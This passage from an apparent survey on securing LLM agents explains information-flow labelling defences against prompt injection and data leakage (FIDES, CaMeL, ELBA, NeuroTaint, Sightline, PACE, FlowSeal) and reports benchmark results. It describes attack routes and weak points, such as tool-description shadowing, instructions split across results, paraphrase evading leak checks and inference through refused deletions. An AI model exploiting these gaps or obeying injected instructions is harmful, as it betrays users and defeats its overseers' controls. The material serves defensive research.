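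Hiding data from an agent can also lead it to guess badly. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a transaction for a large amount and changed the password without opening the hidden description. The change broke no policy because the decision used only trusted fields.

### Enforcing labels through a programming language

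Zhou and colleagues' language-based agent control (LBAC) builds restrictions into the language the model writes its programs in. Their implementation, ELBA, uses Haskell, where a program's type can limit what it may do.

1. The developer chooses the functions that the model may use and the type that its program must have.
2. The model writes a program. If the program could do something its type forbids, the type checker rejects it, and the model tries again.
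3. As the program runs, its current label becomes more restrictive with each piece of labelled data it reads. A library checks the label before each write.
4. If a result has to change the plan, the program passes it to a sub-agent, which writes a new program under the same policy or a stricter one.

Unlike the quarantined model in the dual-model pattern, a sub-agent can use tools, but its label limits what it can do after it reads untrusted data. The main program can run the sub-agent in isolation and receive a sealed result, so that the main program's label does not change.

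In this system, a program that fetches an untrusted page must isolate the fetch if it will then write to a trusted destination. Otherwise, the fetch changes the current label and the library blocks the write, even though the model wrote both calls together before the page arrived.

The four designs differ in how they handle grouped calls and changes of plan:

| Design | Calls written before results arrive | If a result must change the plan | What the guarantee assumes |
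|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Calls whose arguments are known or stored in variables | The planner cannot react | The planner never receives untrusted text |
| CaMeL | The whole program | The program can't be rewritten | The user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy |
| FIDES | One per message in the formal model; a batch would share one label | The planner asks for a limited answer or opens the variable | The models, tool descriptions and labels are trustworthy |
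| LBAC | A whole program, with checks as it runs | A sub-agent writes a new program | The type system, library and policy are correct |

Because FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, its guarantee does not cover shadowing. LBAC's proof, by contrast, holds for any program the model writes, so it doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. It also shows the number of successful attacks in a separate test, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

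| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Label checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Label checks, untrusted data hidden | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The second row shows how much work label creep can block. The travel tasks were an exception because the policies allowed most of the tools they needed even after the agent had read untrusted text. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the agent in the second row, averaged over the four environments. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 16 points.

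FIDES relies on both hidden variables and label checks. With hidden variables but no label checks, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open the variables and follow instructions it found inside.

The perfect security scores depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues knew where the attacks would appear, and marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. A developer labelling a new set of tools would not have that information.

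Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using the same models. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when it was not under attack.

| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
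| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With policies on, ELBA completed more tasks than CaMeL with every model, and the gap was clearer in tests with attacks. Across 105 pairs of a task and an attack, where every attack used the same simple wording, ELBA completed 43 to 52 tasks and CaMeL 23 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because its agents write new programs as data arrives. Each system used its own policies, so the designs may not explain the whole difference in results.

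CaMeL's fixed plan appears to limit it less than its policies do. Costa and colleagues classified 9 of the 21 Slack tasks as needing different tool calls depending on the data. Without policies, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the 21 tasks, so it must have solved some of those nine, presumably with loops or conditions that the planner wrote in advance.

No attack succeeded against either system, even without policies, so this comparison does not show whether the policies add any security. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test on ELBA, forcing sub-agents to carry out any attack they read. Without policies, 16% to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The policies stopped every attack but reduced task completion from 67–76% to 40–48%.

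### Finding which data influenced a call

These systems block useful work partly because they assume everything in the context influences the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies the related problem of deciding which parts of a context to label separately. It also suggests labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each input.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which, after an agent has finished, looks for evidence that untrusted results influenced its calls. It compares the text of each important call with earlier untrusted results to find shared wording or similar meaning. If it finds no match, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the untrusted result.

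The researchers tested it on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to an important action. They compared it with a simplified system based on FIDES that mostly looked for a path from a source to a sink.

| Type of scenario | Real flow? | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES-style system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence spread over several fragments | Yes | 15 | 15 | 6 |
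| Source changes the action but its text does not appear | Yes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Data passes between sessions or agents | Yes | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Several sources or overlapping topics | No | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Source and sink both used, but unconnected | No | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| All scenarios with a real flow | Yes | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| All scenarios without one | No | 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint did much better overall, but it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios with several sources or overlapping topics. This is a serious weakness for agents with many tools, because the tools' results often cover the same subject. If a trusted booking record and an untrusted web page describe the same hotel, NeuroTaint may attribute the agent's text to the wrong one.

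NeuroTaint divides a long source into chunks and compares each with the agent's action. Its 15 multi-fragment successes therefore don't show that it would catch an instruction split between separate tool results, as in the attack by Lee and colleagues.

The comparison probably understates what FIDES can do. The FIDES-style system flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it did not recognise those frameworks' tools properly. FIDES can also block an action before it happens, whereas NeuroTaint reports it afterwards.

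### Removing labels that are not needed

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) estimates influence from inside the model by measuring attention, the weights that control how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. Models often read text without using it, so the researchers trained a classifier on labelled examples to distinguish text that is used from text that is only read. They set the classifier's threshold to limit the average share of real data flows it misses.

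Sightline was tested on 120 turns from AgentDojo runs in which an agent using Qwen3-8B was under attack. With the limit set at 5%, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real flows. Under a policy that blocked important actions with untrusted labels, none of the 34 attack calls got through. This is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

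Methods that remove one input at a time to see whether the output changes can fail when two results contain the same fact. Removing either one may change nothing, so the method can classify both as irrelevant. In a test with two extra copies of a value, the accuracy score of one such method fell from at least 92.9 to between 54.0 and 68.8, where 50 is no better than chance. Sightline scored at least 99.0. NeuroTaint also replaces sources one at a time, so its final test may have the same weakness when several results repeat an instruction.

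A developer who removes labels accepts some missed flows in return for less blocked work. Small error rates add up over a long task. If a system had an independent 5% chance of missing each real flow, it would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20 flows. With a 1% limit, that chance would fall to 18%, but the system would remove fewer unnecessary labels. Sightline's limit also assumes that new cases resemble those used to set it, and an attacker may create cases that do not.

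### Combining origin with permission

Immediately before each tool call, *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for a path from untrusted or private data to an unsafe action. It also compares the call's effects, such as who would receive a message, with permissions derived only from the user's request, so a tool result can't give the agent new permissions.

The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Agents with PACE had a task completion rate at most three percentage points lower than that of unprotected agents. In a small test with attackers that adapted to the defence, none of 30 attempts to exceed the user's permissions succeeded.

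These results are more informative about permissions than about tracking. When the researchers removed parts of PACE in turn, they found that most of the security came from checking each call's effects. The version they tested could also allow an authorised call that the path check had marked for blocking. PACE's formal guarantee applies to a stricter version that keeps such calls blocked, and the experiments did not measure how much useful work that version would prevent.

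PACE also searches outgoing calls for private data, including data in common encodings, but this search can miss paraphrases, translations and text split into pieces.

### False content with the right label

Suppose the hotel's page gives a false price. The application labels the price untrusted, the quarantined model extracts it, and the assistant sends it to Priya in a permitted email. Every label is correct and the attacker has not chosen any of the assistant's actions, but Priya receives the wrong price. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case in which a malicious email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.

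*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between data that influences a conclusion and evidence that supports it. Tracking can show that the price came from the hotel's page, but not that the price is correct. A stricter policy could require important values to come from a trusted source, if there is one.

Zhou and colleagues tried this with bibliographies by letting ELBA write only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of its 925 citations had invented details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent that searched the web. The rule works as long as the database is accurate, but it doesn't ensure that a paper supports the claim it is cited for.

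### Private conclusions need their own policy

The rule for combining labels also handles inferred facts badly. In the earlier expense example, four records together suggest that an employee is looking for another job. If only the employee may read these records, the combined label blocks the whole report, including the amounts that the manager needs. If the manager may read each record, the combined label lets the report include the conclusion about the job search.

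The second problem is that the rule lets anyone who may read every input also read whatever can be inferred from them. It therefore does not protect secrets like those in TOP-Bench, which emerge only when several results are combined.

An agent can reveal a fact through what it leaves unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who asks an agent to clean up a shared page containing true and false claims about someone's health. The agent writes nothing private, but the attacker can tell which claims are true from the entries it refuses to delete.

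The FlowSeal defence checks every attempt to write or share data. When necessary, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records, without seeing the attacker's conversation. In its developers' tests, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of private items, and agents using it completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. These tests excluded prompt injection, and the comparison with protected records still depends on a model's judgement.

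For the expense report, the employer could set a policy that the manager receives only the date, amount and business purpose of each expense. The application could then build the report from those three fields and ask the employee to approve any additional explanation.
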